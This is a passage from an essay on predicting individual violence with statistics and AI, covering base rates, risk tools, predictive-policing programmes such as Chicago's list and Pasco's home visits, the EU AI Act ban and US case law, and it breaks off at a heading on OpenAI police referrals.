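She can tell Hale that the chance is 43 per cent, and it will still be 43 per cent after he has heard it. In 1954 the social scientist Herbert Simon used the same idea to show that a published election forecast can account for its own effect on voters, as long as their response has no sudden jumps. The contrary version of Hale jumps from being certain to attack to being certain not to, so no figure would still be correct after he heard it. Computer scientists call the effect of a prediction on what it predicts "performativity", and Raji and colleagues mention recent work on models that take it into account.

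A forecast can also depend on what the forecaster does. In Kaiserman's story, Rosie commits the assault only because Jim locks her up for it. Kaiserman thinks the story seems absurd because Jim could often know about the assault only if he already knew that he would lock her up, which is what he is supposed to be deciding. The absurdity disappears if an oracle tells Jim about the assault without telling him its cause. The officer can avoid Jim's problem by forecasting what Hale would do if she left him alone, because she then doesn't have to predict her own decision before making it.

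None of this is a good reason to keep the forecast from Hale, because if hearing it makes him stay at home, Ames will be safe even though the forecast turns out to be wrong.

### Checking a forecast after preventing the act

Suppose the officer detains Hale for the week and nobody attacks Ames. Either the forecast was right and the detention saved her, or it was wrong and Hale lost a week for nothing. Statisticians write Y(0) for what would happen if officials left him alone and Y(1) for what would happen if they intervened, and only one of the two can be observed. Raji and colleagues call the resulting gaps in official data "selective labels". For example, a court that detains a defendant before trial never finds out whether he would have appeared at trial if released.

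The problem gets worse as a system gains influence. If the police detain all 100 men whom a system rates as 60 per cent likely to attack and there are no attacks, the record looks the same whether 60 of them would have attacked or none. A developer who trains the next version on that record might conclude that such men are harmless. Conversely, if a city starts a programme that reduces violence, a model trained on earlier data may overestimate the present danger. Raji and colleagues use the term "zombie predictions" for forecasts based on conditions that no longer hold.

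The police could learn more by choosing some of the flagged men at random and leaving them alone. This would let them estimate how many men in the group would have attacked, but it would never show whether Hale, in his cell, was one of them. People might accept such an experiment for missed court dates, but they would hardly accept it for murder, because someone would have to read a credible forecast and do nothing. Researchers therefore often test tools on old records, where the score had no influence on what happened. That is safer, but people and policing may have changed since.

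### One killer in ten thousand

The rarity of an act causes a different problem, which would remain even if researchers could observe everything. If 100 people in a population of 1,000,000 will kill someone within a year, a test that catches 95 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else will flag 95 future killers and 9,999 other people.

| | Will kill | Will not kill | Total |
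|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The positive predictive value is 95 / 10,094, or about 0.94 per cent, so more than 99 in every 100 flagged people would not have killed anyone. If the police detained everyone flagged, they would confine about 105 harmless people for each killer. Harmless people outnumber killers by nearly ten thousand to one, so even a 1 per cent error rate flags far more harmless people than killers.

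Catching more of the killers would barely raise the positive predictive value, which would still be under 1 per cent if the test found all 100. To raise it substantially, the test has to flag fewer harmless people. For 95 per cent of the flagged people to be killers, the test could wrongly flag only five people in the whole population, since 95 / (95 + 5) = 0.95. That is about one harmless person in 200,000, whereas the original test flags one in 100.

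Overall accuracy is therefore a misleading measure for rare acts. The test classifies about 99 per cent of people correctly, but a system that never flagged anyone would classify 99.99 per cent correctly and find no killers.

Psychiatrists have debated the same arithmetic. *Violence risk assessment as a medical intervention* reports an argument by George Szmukler and others that violence among people with mental disorders is too rare for even a highly accurate instrument to avoid many false alarms. An example is OxMIV, a web calculator that estimates the risk of violent crime for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. According to *Prediction of Violence, Suicide Behaviors and Suicide Ideation*, it flagged 62 per cent of those who committed violent crimes and correctly cleared 94 per cent of the others, but only 11 per cent of the people it flagged committed such crimes. These figures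 imply that about 1.2 per cent of the people assessed committed a violent crime, which is low but more than a hundred times the rate of killing in the invented population.

### Tests of risk tools up to 2023

The best-known summary of how such tools perform, *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012), combined studies of nine widely used tools. The studies followed 24,847 people in 13 countries, many of them prisoners or psychiatric patients, for about four years on average. Nearly a quarter offended in that time.

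The tools for predicting violence rated 92 per cent of the people who became violent as moderate or high risk, but gave a low rating to only 36 per cent of those who did not. In the median sample, 41 per cent of people rated moderate or high risk went on to be violent, compared with about 9 per cent of those rated low risk. Fazel and colleagues concluded that the tools could roughly sort groups by risk and were useful for screening out low-risk people. They also concluded that the tools could not safely predict what one person would do, and should not decide detention or release by themselves.

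Even the figure of 41 per cent depended on violence being common, since the median base rate in these samples was 32 per cent. If a tool had the same error rates in the invented population of a million, it would flag 92 of the killers and about 640,000 harmless people. Real error rates would change in a new population, so the calculation can't forecast how any tool would perform, but it shows that results from a secure hospital are a poor guide to screening a city.

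Risk scores are better at ranking people. Researchers measure this with the area under the curve, or AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person who became violent had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who didn't. A coin toss gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Fazel and colleagues found a median of 0.72 for the violence tools and noted that established scores for predicting heart disease do about as well. Overestimating risk can do more harm in court than in medicine, however, because it may keep a harmless person in prison rather than lead to an unnecessary prescription.

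Ranking hadn't clearly improved a decade later. Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues (2023), in *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations*, reviewed 50 studies of 10,460 people leaving secure psychiatric hospitals. The pooled AUCs for violent reoffending ranged from 0.64 to 0.72, depending on the tool. They judged 49 of the 50 studies to be at high risk of bias. Only one study reported calibration, which is whether about 30 per cent of the people given a 30 per cent forecast do what it predicts. An officer acting on a figure such as Owen Carver's 30 per cent needs this information, because a tool can rank people well and still give them all probabilities that are far too high.

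Those tools use fairly short checklists, so perhaps richer data and modern statistics would do better. The Fragile Families Challenge, which the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, tested this on ordinary life events. The organizers gave 160 research teams nearly 13,000 variables about more than 4,000 American families, collected from a child's birth to age nine. The teams predicted six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted, and the organizers compared the predictions with data the teams had not seen. On a scale where 0 is no better than guessing the average and 1 is perfect prediction, the best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other outcomes. A simple model with four variables did almost as well. The teams worked with survey answers and the methods of the late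 2010s, so their results don't set a limit on how well AI that can read a person's messages could predict.

### Laboratory choices and survey answers

More recent AI systems predict some human choices much better than a simple model can. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) further trained the language model Llama 3.1 70B on more than ten million choices made by 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments. In many of the experiments, participants chose repeatedly between options with uncertain rewards. Nature published the work in 2025 as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*.

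Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90 per cent of the participants and had it predict the choices of the rest. Before each choice, it received the instructions and the person's earlier choices in the experiment. They scored each prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability the model had given to the option the person chose, so a lower average was better. Centaur averaged 0.44, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 64 per cent for the chosen option. The original Llama averaged 0.58 (about 56 per cent) and specialised psychological models 0.56 (about 57 per cent). Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where they could be compared.

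Centaur also did well on some tasks outside its training, such as a game with three slot machines, when the closest games in its training had two. This is an advance in predicting what strangers do in experiments. But 64 per cent is far from certainty, and Centaur had the person's recent choices to base its predictions on.

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, showed how a model can predict people's next choices well without behaving like them. In one task, the first slot machine pays out 80 per cent of the time and the second 20 per cent, until the odds reverse halfway through. People notice after a few losses and switch. A crude model that predicts each person will repeat their last choice is right almost every time, except at the switch. But when the model plays the task itself, it keeps choosing the same machine even after the odds reverse.

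When Namazova and colleagues let Centaur play by itself, it adapted only weakly after the reversal and in some runs never switched. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur explored much as people do in another task, which varies how many choices the player has left. Namazova and colleagues measured behaviour in that task differently and found that Centaur did not show the main effect the task was designed to reveal. Centaur also did worse than a specialised model on a card-sorting test it had not been trained on. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that hidden regularities in the training data may explain part of Centaur's success.

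The crude model shows why high accuracy can be misleading when predicting crime. A prediction that Hale will do tomorrow what he did today will nearly always be right. But if Hale has never been violent, that prediction would be wrong on the day of a first attack, which is the one day the officer cares about.

Other researchers simulate particular people. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which answered survey questions as each person. The model matched about 69 per cent of people's answers. People repeated about 81 per cent of their own answers two weeks later, so Park and colleagues described the model as 85 per cent as accurate as the participants were at reproducing their own answers.

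In 2025, Tianyi Peng and colleagues ran a tougher test, comparing people in 19 studies with their "digital twins", simulations built from detailed personal data. The twins matched about 75 per cent of the answers, but so did simulated people built from demographic facts alone. The correlation between the twins' answers and the real people's averaged only about 0.2, although the detailed personal data raised it. Much of the accuracy therefore came from knowing how people usually answer. Newer language models may do better, but a system that is right about three answers in four would be useless for finding 100 killers among a million people.

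Laboratory choices and survey answers are also easier to predict than violence. In an experiment, researchers fix the options and people choose repeatedly with little at stake, so a model can learn from many examples of every choice. Most people never commit a serious attack, and someone who does may do it only once, in circumstances nobody has recorded before. Success at predicting laboratory choices or survey answers is therefore at most weak evidence of success at predicting violence.

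### Predicting who will offend

Some newer evidence concerns misconduct itself. In a study of *The Risk Screener Violence (RS-V)*, a tool for use in prisons, researchers rated detainees from past records and checked what they had done over four months. Of those rated as low concern, 4.3 per cent were involved in violent incidents, compared with 14.3 per cent of those rated moderate and 31.8 per cent of those rated serious. The ratings were clearly informative, but most people in the highest group were not violent, and because the lowest group was by far the largest, it included more than a quarter of those who were.

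Machine learning has had mixed results at one British police force. Wilding and Burgess, in *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn’t be trusted*, obtained performance figures for 13 models that Avon and Somerset Police had used or tested between 2017 and 2024. For more than three years, fewer than one in ten people flagged as high risk by a burglary model went on to offend. The force said it never deployed this model. Eticas, a firm that audits AI systems, reviewed the figures and found that most of the models wrongly flagged a high proportion of people. Futurism reports that an earlier British system, meant to predict who would commit gun or knife crime within two years, proved unusable and never went into service.

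The model behind the force's Offender Management App has better figures. According to those the police supplied in July 2025, three in four of the people it flagged did offend, though it found only one in three of those who offended. The first figure is well above the 41 per cent in the 2012 review, but the two aren't directly comparable, because the app's model covers offending in general, which is much more common than serious violence. The force also told one man that he had no score because nothing had linked him to an offence in the past two years. This suggests that the model scores only recent suspects, which would give it a high base rate. Its figures come from police records, so if officers watch flagged people more closely, they may record more of their offences and make the model look more accurate than it is.

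None of these results comes close to a rate as low as one false flag in 200,000 harmless people. They also concern general risk, whereas the report on Hale names a victim and a week.

### What better AI could change

An AI system that reads people's messages could have a person's own account of what he intends, which the older tools lacked. This helps mainly by narrowing the population to be tested. Suppose 1,000 of the million people have described a detailed plan to kill someone, and 20 of them would carry it out. If a further test has the same error rates in this group as before, it will flag 19 of the 20 and about 10 of the other 980. About two thirds of the people flagged would then be dangerous, compared with under 1 per cent when the test covered everyone.

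This gain depends on the further test finding something besides the plan, since all 1,000 people have one. It might find, for example, that some of them have also bought a weapon or asked where the victim parks. The system would still miss the other 80 killers, who told nobody, unless it also searched the general population, which would bring back the false flags. And people may stop writing down their plans once they know that someone is reading.

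More frequent data could also help. A system that has data showing Hale leaving home with a knife and driving towards Ames's street can predict the next ten minutes far better than it could have predicted the week. But by then there may be no time to send a counsellor or have a conversation, and the officer may have to use force. Forecasts tend to become more reliable as the time for gentler responses runs out. But a shorter forecast isn't automatically better. Ogonah and colleagues found that the tools ranked people no better over periods of up to a year than over more than five years, though none of these periods was as short as Hale's week.

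Murder would remain rare even with better AI, so developers would have few cases to learn from and would need very large tests to show that false flags were rare enough. To be 95 per cent confident that a system wrongly flags fewer than one harmless person in 200,000, they would have to run it on about 600,000 harmless people without a single false flag. Old records might supply such a sample, but if the system relied on new kinds of data, developers would have to wait until enough people had produced them.

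AI also cannot determine what Hale would have done if the officer had left him alone. A very good model might estimate it, but the estimate would be another forecast. To check it, researchers would need to study similar people whom the police had not stopped, and there would be fewer of these people every year if the police trusted their system.

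## What happened when institutions acted on predictions

Police forces have acted without near-perfect forecasts. Several have ranked people by risk and then visited, watched or searched those near the top, and a few programmes have offered such people help instead. Unlike the report on Hale, most of the scores didn't specify a victim or a week, but the programmes show what officials do with a forecast.

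### Chicago's Strategic Subjects List

In March 2013 the Chicago Police Department gave its district commanders a list of 426 people thought to be at very high risk of gun violence. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated the list's first year for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. The model behind the list forecast who would be murdered and did not predict who would commit murder. It counted how many of the people arrested with someone were later murdered, and how many murder victims had been arrested with any of that person's co-arrestees.

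Three of the 426 people on the list were killed in the following year. That is 0.7 per cent, more than 200 times the rate among residents with no criminal record. But Chicago had 405 homicides that year, so even if the police had prevented those three killings, there would still have been 402.

Commanders received almost no guidance on what to do with the names. The researchers watched 48 presentations to senior officers, and in more than two thirds of them nobody mentioned the list. Most districts told officers to visit the people on it or speak to them if they saw them. In one district, the commander or her designee visited people with someone from a non-profit organisation to warn them that they were in danger of being killed.

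Saunders and colleagues compared people on the list with similar people who were not on it. Officers recorded more contact with the listed people, but listed people were just as likely as the others to be shot or killed. Homicides fell across the city, but they had been falling before the list existed. The only clear difference in gun violence was that listed people were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, based on just nine arrests. The police said this was because officers searched the list for suspects after shootings. The researchers found that more plausible than the list having provoked shootings, but they couldn't rule out the second explanation.

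A forecast that a man might be shot had therefore become a reason to suspect him of shooting someone else. He could fairly complain that the police had treated a danger to him as evidence against him, even if the forecast had been more accurate. The developers later reported that 29 per cent of the top 400 people in an improved version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. The police still needed to know which of them were likely attackers and which were likely victims. Chicago stopped using the list in 2019.

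### Pasco County's home visits

The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, gave its deputies much clearer instructions. McGrory and Bedi (2020) investigated its programme in *Targeted*, published by the Tampa Bay Times. A computer gave people points for being a suspect and for every arrest, even if prosecutors dropped the charges. People also scored higher if they appeared in five or more police reports, even as a witness or victim. Analysts then chose 100 "prolific offenders", whom the office's manual described as "not likely to reform".

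From September 2015, deputies made more than 12,500 checks on targeted people. They went to the home of 15-year-old Rio Wojtecki at least 21 times in about four months. His only arrest had been for sneaking into carports and stealing motorized bicycles, and he already had a probation officer. Dalanea Taylor had a long record of burglary and car theft, but nine months after leaving prison she had not been arrested again. Deputies told her they would keep monitoring her for a "couple of years". Because nothing she did could end the monitoring sooner, it is close to the lasting status of "continuing suspect" that Duff rejects.

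Royce Rodgers, a former corporal, said his captain had told him to make the visits aggressive enough that people would want to move. If a family wouldn't cooperate, his team looked for violations such as long grass or faded mailbox numbers. Deputies fined one target's mother $2,500 for keeping five chickens. Rodgers was suing the sheriff's office, but McGrory and Bedi also had dispatch logs and body-camera video. Of the 21 families they interviewed, a few parents welcomed the visits or didn't mind them. The others called them unhelpful or unbearable.

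The sheriff's office credited the programme with a fall in burglaries and thefts. But property crime fell by a similar amount in the seven largest neighbouring police areas, while violent crime rose only in Pasco. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the visits, but it gives no sign that they reduced crime.

The office also kept a list of schoolchildren it considered "at risk". Getting a single D in a semester or being the victim of a crime could put a pupil on it, according to Techdirt's *Florida Sheriff’s Office Agrees To End ‘Predictive Policing’ Program That Targeted Students*.

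The Institute for Justice (2021), a non-profit law firm, sued on behalf of residents, and the case settled just before trial. According to the firm's account in *Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024), the sheriff admitted that the visits had violated the plaintiffs' rights under the First, Fourth and Fourteenth Amendments, and promised never to revive the programme. His office called the $105,000 settlement "strictly a financial decision" and said a court had found its written policies constitutional, in a statement carried by 101.5 The Vibe (*Pasco County Sheriff's Office Settles Predictive Policing Case*). Both accounts can be true, since deputies can break the law while carrying out a lawful policy.

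Pasco came closer to prepunishment than any other programme described here. In its manual, the office warned that the strategy would have no impact on an offender who felt that "their punishment is menial". Deputies fined people and visited them at night because of what they might do, though no court had convicted anyone of the predicted offences. They did the same to parents about whom nobody had made any prediction. Even a perfect forecast about Rio would not have justified the two tickets they gave his mother for missing house numbers and a broken-down car.

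### Risk scores in Britain

Avon and Somerset Police, whose models made many of the errors described earlier, also worked with Bristol City Council on a database covering nearly half a million residents. Two of the database's models scored children for their risk of sexual or criminal exploitation. The intended response was help, usually from social workers. Gary Davies, who led the project, told Wilding and Burgess that residents didn't mind officials using their data to support them but didn't want it used against them.

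Independent reviewers in 2023 found the database useful to child protection staff but considered the risk scores its weakest element. At first, the scores mostly identified children whom social workers already knew. Then the police stopped using the council's data and the scores got worse. One employee complained that recent victims of sexual offences scored lower than burglars, and another gave up checking the 30 names on the list because it took so long. The council had abandoned both models by June 2023. The reviewers couldn't find the source code, and public records requests turned up no record of the decision to stop using the models, so it is now very hard to tell whether the scores helped or harmed any child.

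A false alarm does less harm when the response is an offer of help, but that offer doesn't reach an endangered child whom the model fails to flag. Poor predictions can therefore do harm even when institutions use them only to offer help, especially if staff spend their time on the wrong children.

The police replied that they update or switch off models that have problems, and that they were looking for an independent reviewer. The force's ethics group for data science had never met. A spokesperson said this was because no model had raised a potential ethical issue. The council said that analytics had never replaced professional judgment. It still scores children for the risk that they will leave school without further education, training or a job. The government has created a £75 million body, PoliceAI, to help spread AI tools among police forces.

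Britain's Ministry of Justice has also tried to predict who will kill. Statewatch's *UK Ministry of Justice secretly developing murder prediction system* describes a "Homicide Prediction Project" that the ministry ran with the Home Office and two police forces. Officials later renamed it "sharing data to improve risk assessment", according to The Guardian's *UK creating ‘murder prediction’ tool to identify people most likely to kill* (2025). A Big Issue article opposing the project says the government calls it a trial that does not inform operational policing. If so, there is not yet any police response to its predictions to evaluate.

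The UK Ministry of Justice already scores prisoners and people on probation for their risk of reoffending. Statewatch's *UK over 1,300 people profiled daily by Ministry of Justice AI system* reports 9,420 assessments in a single week. Some prisoners complain that they can't correct false information in the system and so can't challenge the evidence behind their risk scores.

### Traffic stops chosen from financial data

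US Border Patrol uses forecasts to pick drivers for local police to stop. *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* (Cox, 2026) describes units called Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams. In May, an analyst on one of these teams told the Montana Highway Patrol about Kyle Olson, who was driving home from California to Wisconsin and was not suspected of a specific crime. Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data* reports that the analyst had reviewed Olson's criminal history and noticed financial activity that he associated with drug trafficking.

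The sergeant who stopped Olson said the car's licence plate was partly obstructed. Officers found marijuana products in the car and charged him with driving under the influence, and he later faced a charge of possession with intent to distribute. He learned about the analyst's tip only from a document disclosed in his case.

This kind of forecast is mostly about what a driver may already be carrying. If officers find drugs, a court can punish an act that has already happened, so the objection from desert doesn't apply. The other objections still apply, because the officers act on a statistical pattern and the driver can't explain his bank records if they talk to him only about his licence plate. According to The New Republic's *Secret DHS Unit Pulling People Over Based on Their Financial Data*, Border Patrol's parent agency replied that its work complies with the law and that disclosing its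 methods could endanger operations. Secrecy may well stop smugglers from adapting, but it also makes the real reason for a stop harder for a judge to examine.

In WVIA's *A look at the secretive unit inside Department of Homeland Security* (2026), an interviewer suggested to Cox that the system had worked because police caught someone. Cox called this a fair criticism but pointed to the case of Alek Schott, a Texan who had done nothing wrong. *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with 'suspicious' travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025) reports that Schott had stayed overnight about 80 miles from the Mexican border for a business meeting. After a tip based on his travel, deputies held him by the road for over an hour, searched his car and found nothing. "Nine times out of 10, this is what happens," one of them said. In another case, police arrested a delivery driver because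 he was carrying cash. Prosecutors never charged him, but his employer estimates that the case cost $20,000 in legal fees.

A former agent claimed to have found contraband in 85 per cent of his cases, while another former official knew of no seizure that came from travel patterns alone. Olson's arrest shows that the system is sometimes right, but we can't tell how often without a count of the searches that find nothing.

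### How policing can confirm its own forecasts

Police records cover the crimes that officers and residents notice, which depends partly on where officers are. Suppose two districts, North and South, each have 100 thefts a month. Residents normally report 20 in each, and a patrol discovers 10 more wherever it goes. In January one more resident of North happens to report a theft, so the system sends the patrol there.

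| | Recorded in North | Recorded in South |
|---|---|---|
| January, no patrol | 21 | 20 |
| February, patrol in North | 30 | 20 |
| March, patrol in North | 30 | 20 |

A chance difference of one theft has become a steady difference of ten, although thefts are equally common in both districts. An analyst who looked only at the records would think the forecast had been right. In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran a commercial forecasting method on drug arrests in Oakland, California. It would have sent police mainly to neighbourhoods where they already made many arrests, although survey data suggested that drug use was more evenly spread across the city. In 2018 Danielle Ensign and colleagues showed that a system can reduce the problem by giving less weight to crimes that officers find in places they visit often.

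The same thing can happen to a person. In Pasco, deputies arrested Robert Jones, the father of one target, three times in about three months. Prosecutors dropped the charges from the first and third arrests, but the office's scoring rules counted arrests even if the charges were dropped. A visit prompted by a high score could therefore lead to an arrest that raised the score. Deputies also recorded information about the relatives and friends they met, which could bring new people to the analysts' attention.

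Forecasts can be useful despite feedback. Mohler (2015) reports an experiment in which patrols guided by forecasts of where crime would occur reduced crime by an average of 7.4 per cent, while patrols guided by human analysts had no significant effect. However, some of the researchers had developed the software, and Saunders and colleagues cite another trial of location forecasts that found no fall in property crime.

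### Jobs and therapy for men at risk

A later programme, READI Chicago (the Rapid Employment and Development Initiative), responded to forecasts of gun violence by offering men an 18-month job. The job came with cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change harmful patterns of thinking. An algorithm identified some of the men from police records, outreach workers recommended others, and a third group was leaving custody.

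In *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence* (2024), Monica Bhatt and colleagues reported a randomised trial of a programme to prevent gun violence, with 2,456 men. The men were in danger, with 11 shooting and homicide victimisations per 100 men in the control group over 20 months. Of the men offered a place, 55 per cent started the programme.

The trial found no statistically significant change in its primary outcome, an index of three measures of serious violence. One of the three, arrests for shootings and homicides, fell by 65 per cent, but the p-value was 0.13 after correction for testing several outcomes, so the fall could be due to chance. The researchers had also planned in advance to examine the men whom outreach workers had recommended. Among these men, arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 79 per cent and victimisations by 43 per cent, and both results remained significant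 after correction.

Outreach workers may have chosen men who were ready to accept help, which police records wouldn't show. This fits Raji and colleagues' distinction between people at high risk and people who would benefit from an intervention. The improvement was concentrated among men whom outreach workers recommended and the algorithm also rated as high-risk, so the two methods may work best together.

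A man READI wrongly identified as dangerous received a job offer he could refuse, while someone wrongly identified in Pasco might receive months of visits from deputies. READI still doesn't prove that help prevents violence in general.

### Taking away guns temporarily

More than twenty American states allow extreme risk protection orders, often called red flag orders. Police officers, and in many states relatives, can ask a judge to bar someone from having guns because he seems likely to hurt himself or others. A judge can usually grant a short emergency order without hearing from that person, but the person can contest a longer one, which typically lasts up to a year.

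Jeffrey Swanson and colleagues studied 762 gun removals under an early Connecticut law and estimated in 2017 that every 10 to 20 removals prevented one suicide. A later study of four states, also led by Swanson, estimated roughly one for every 20 orders. The estimates depend on how much deadlier guns are than other common methods. The researchers counted suicides among people who had lost their guns, used known death rates to infer how many had attempted suicide, and calculated how many more would have died if some of them had still had guns. Nobody can observe that last number, and there has been no randomised trial, so the result depends on assumptions about how many people would have used a gun.

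If the estimate is about right, roughly 19 in 20 orders prevent no suicide, although they may prevent other harm. That would be a terrible record for a system that locked people up. It is much easier to defend when someone who would have been safe anyway loses his guns for a year and can argue his case before a judge. Even so, the order may embarrass him and make him feel less able to protect himself.

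The evidence about violence towards others is weaker. In 2019 Garen Wintemute and colleagues described 21 Californian cases in which judges issued orders after people had threatened or seemed likely to carry out mass shootings. None of the shootings happened, but without a comparison group no one can tell how many would have happened without the orders. A judge could use such an order to stop Hale buying a gun, though Hale could still attack Ames with a knife.

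### How people respond to being predicted

A forecast can affect people even when officials do nothing else. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, tested this in four experiments with 1,305 participants, using a version of Newcomb's problem. Box A always held $1, and Box B held either $3 or nothing. Participants could take both boxes or only Box B. They were told that an AI had already predicted their choice and had put $3 in Box B only if it predicted they would take only Box B. The contents could no longer change, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more than taking only Box B.

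No AI actually predicted anything in either experiment, but in the first, 41 per cent of participants gave up the certain dollar when they thought an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 26 per cent when a random wheel had filled the box. In the second, the figures were 42 to 45 per cent with the supposed AI and 15 per cent with a random device. Across both experiments, the supposed prediction multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39.

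The third experiment used imagined situations, such as a job interview. People made the equivalent choice in 10.6 per cent of cases when nobody had predicted their choice, 26.7 per cent when an AI had, and 36.6 per cent when a human expert had. Human predictions therefore have the effect too, and a psychiatrist's forecast might influence someone more than a computer's.

In the last experiment, people played five rounds and saw the supposed prediction after each one. Some were always predicted to take both boxes, so they kept finding Box B empty, and more of them began to take both. Across the experiment, the accuracy of the fixed predictions rose from 50.7 to 59.2 per cent, although the system had learned nothing. As with the patrol in North, someone who looked only at the results might think the forecasts had improved.

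These choices involved small sums or imaginary situations, and in the first three experiments people had to choose before seeing the prediction. The results don't show that telling Hale he will probably attack Ames would make an attack more likely, but they give the officer a reason to choose her words carefully. She could tell him that his messages have worried people and ask what is going on, without saying that he is going to attack.

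### Separating the response from the forecast

These programmes differed in their forecasts and their responses, so their results can't show that help works better than police pressure. The Chicago list and READI both dealt with people at high risk of gun violence in the same city, but READI responded differently and also used different forecasts, along with outreach workers' recommendations. Some police-led programmes also look promising. In focused deterrence, police and community members warn groups involved in violence about the consequences of more shootings, and usually offer help too. Saunders and colleagues cite a review that found lower crime in those communities. But people chose the targets without an algorithm, and most of the studies didn't follow the individuals afterwards.

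A better test would randomly assign people with similar forecasts to a police visit, an offer of help or no new intervention. None of the programmes here did this, and several left too little information even for a weaker comparison. Border Patrol publishes no success rate, and Bristol's records don't show why its models were dropped. A Florida appeal court found that Pasco's sheriff had unlawfully withheld documents about his programme, according to Southern Legal Counsel, which brought the case. The Telegraph's *Can AI spot a killer?* (2025) quotes a warning that there is no evidence that interventions of this kind work, or that they do no harm.

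Until someone runs such trials, officials can consider what happens to a person if the forecast about him is wrong. Saunders and colleagues argue that in Chicago, false alarms matter little when the response is benign and cheap, but can become a huge problem when it is invasive. They add that failing to predict a shooting also does harm, so doing nothing isn't automatically the safe choice. None of these programmes tested a private conversation with someone about threats he has made against a particular person, which is what the officer might try first with Hale.

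## Where law and AI developers draw the line

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act has forbidden anyone to sell or use an AI system that predicts whether a person will offend "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on their personality traits, as quoted by the law firm Wiggin. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their behaviour. Companies that break the ban can be fined up to 7 per cent of their annual worldwide turnover, according to Evans and Nance's *Prohibited practices under the AI Act*.

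### What the European ban covers

The European Commission published guidelines two days after the ban took effect. In one example, a police force predicts criminal behaviour based solely on people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. The law firm Stevens & Bolton lists other characteristics from the guidelines, including place of birth, number of children and level of debt.

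The ban has an exception for systems that help a person assess whether someone is involved in a crime, provided that the assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. If a witness saw a man carrying stolen goods out of a house, for instance, detectives could use software to help them judge his part in the burglary. They couldn't start with a profile and have an officer approve it. The Act classifies the permitted systems as high-risk and imposes further requirements on them.

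The guidelines also exclude forecasts about places, companies and administrative offences from the ban, as CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices Part I* explains. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red lines under the EU AI Act* therefore describes the ban as limited in scope. The ban would not stop a city from using old crime records to decide where to send patrols, the kind of system Loi and colleagues criticised. Its wording also does not cover forecasts of who will be a victim, such as Chicago's list of people likely to be murdered.

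Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #25* says the ban is meant to ensure that people are judged on their actual behaviour and not on AI predictions. This aim comes closest to the demand for individualized evidence, and to Duff's view that only a person's own conduct can justify withdrawing civic trust from him. The ban applies even if the police only want to offer help, so it doesn't depend on the view that nobody can deserve punishment in advance. It also covers accurate profiles, so it can't be just a precaution against mistakes. People choose their cars and, often, how many children to have, so the objection to using these facts must be that they have nothing to do with a crime, rather than that people can't control them.

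If the report on Hale came only from his age and neighbourhood, the ban would cover the system that produced it. His messages make the case less clear. They are things he did, so a forecast based on them doesn't rest solely on his traits, but software that used them to rate his personality would come close to what the Act forbids. The exception might not apply either, because describing an attack to a chatbot isn't always a crime.

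National authorities enforce the ban and have been able to impose fines since August 2025. No fine or court ruling under Article 5(1)(d) appears to be public so far. It is therefore uncertain how much weight a system must give to facts about a crime before it stops relying "solely" on a profile. For example, adding one old arrest to a long list of personal characteristics may or may not be enough.

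### Three American cases

American constitutional law has no equivalent rule about profiles. In its main decisions on acting before a crime, the Supreme Court has asked what the state is doing to the person and for what purpose.

In *Robinson v. California* (1962), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a state may not make it a crime to be addicted to narcotics. The California law punished a condition rather than an act, so someone could be guilty without ever having used drugs in the state. The Court found this to be cruel and unusual punishment.

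In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed federal judges to detain defendants before trial if no conditions of release would reasonably assure other people's safety. The Court considered this detention regulation rather than punishment. It reasoned that public safety could outweigh a defendant's liberty when the charge was serious and prosecutors had proved the danger at a hearing by clear and convincing evidence.

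In *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997), the Court let Kansas confine a man who had served his sentence for sexual offences against children, because a "mental abnormality" made him likely to commit more. Five justices held that the confinement was civil, since its purpose was neither retribution nor deterrence, and that the law applied only to people who had difficulty controlling their behaviour.

*Robinson* fits the view that punishment requires an act, while the other two decisions resemble the quarantine argument. None of the three would let the officer detain Hale on the forecast alone. Unlike the defendants in *Salerno*, he has not been charged with a crime, and he has no diagnosed disorder. The Court also ruled in *Foucha v. Louisiana* (1992) that a state could not keep a man who was no longer mentally ill in a mental hospital merely because he was dangerous. Morse's rule about desert and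 disease therefore describes much of American law, though detention before trial is a large exception.

Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting in *Salerno*, complained that the government could escape the Constitution's limits on punishment by calling a measure regulation. Beyleveld and Brownsword have a similar worry about the word "preventive". The European ban avoids this problem because it applies whatever officials call their response. But it still lets officials detain someone on other evidence if national law allows it, whereas the American cases limit detention even when the evidence is good.

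### When OpenAI refers a user to the police

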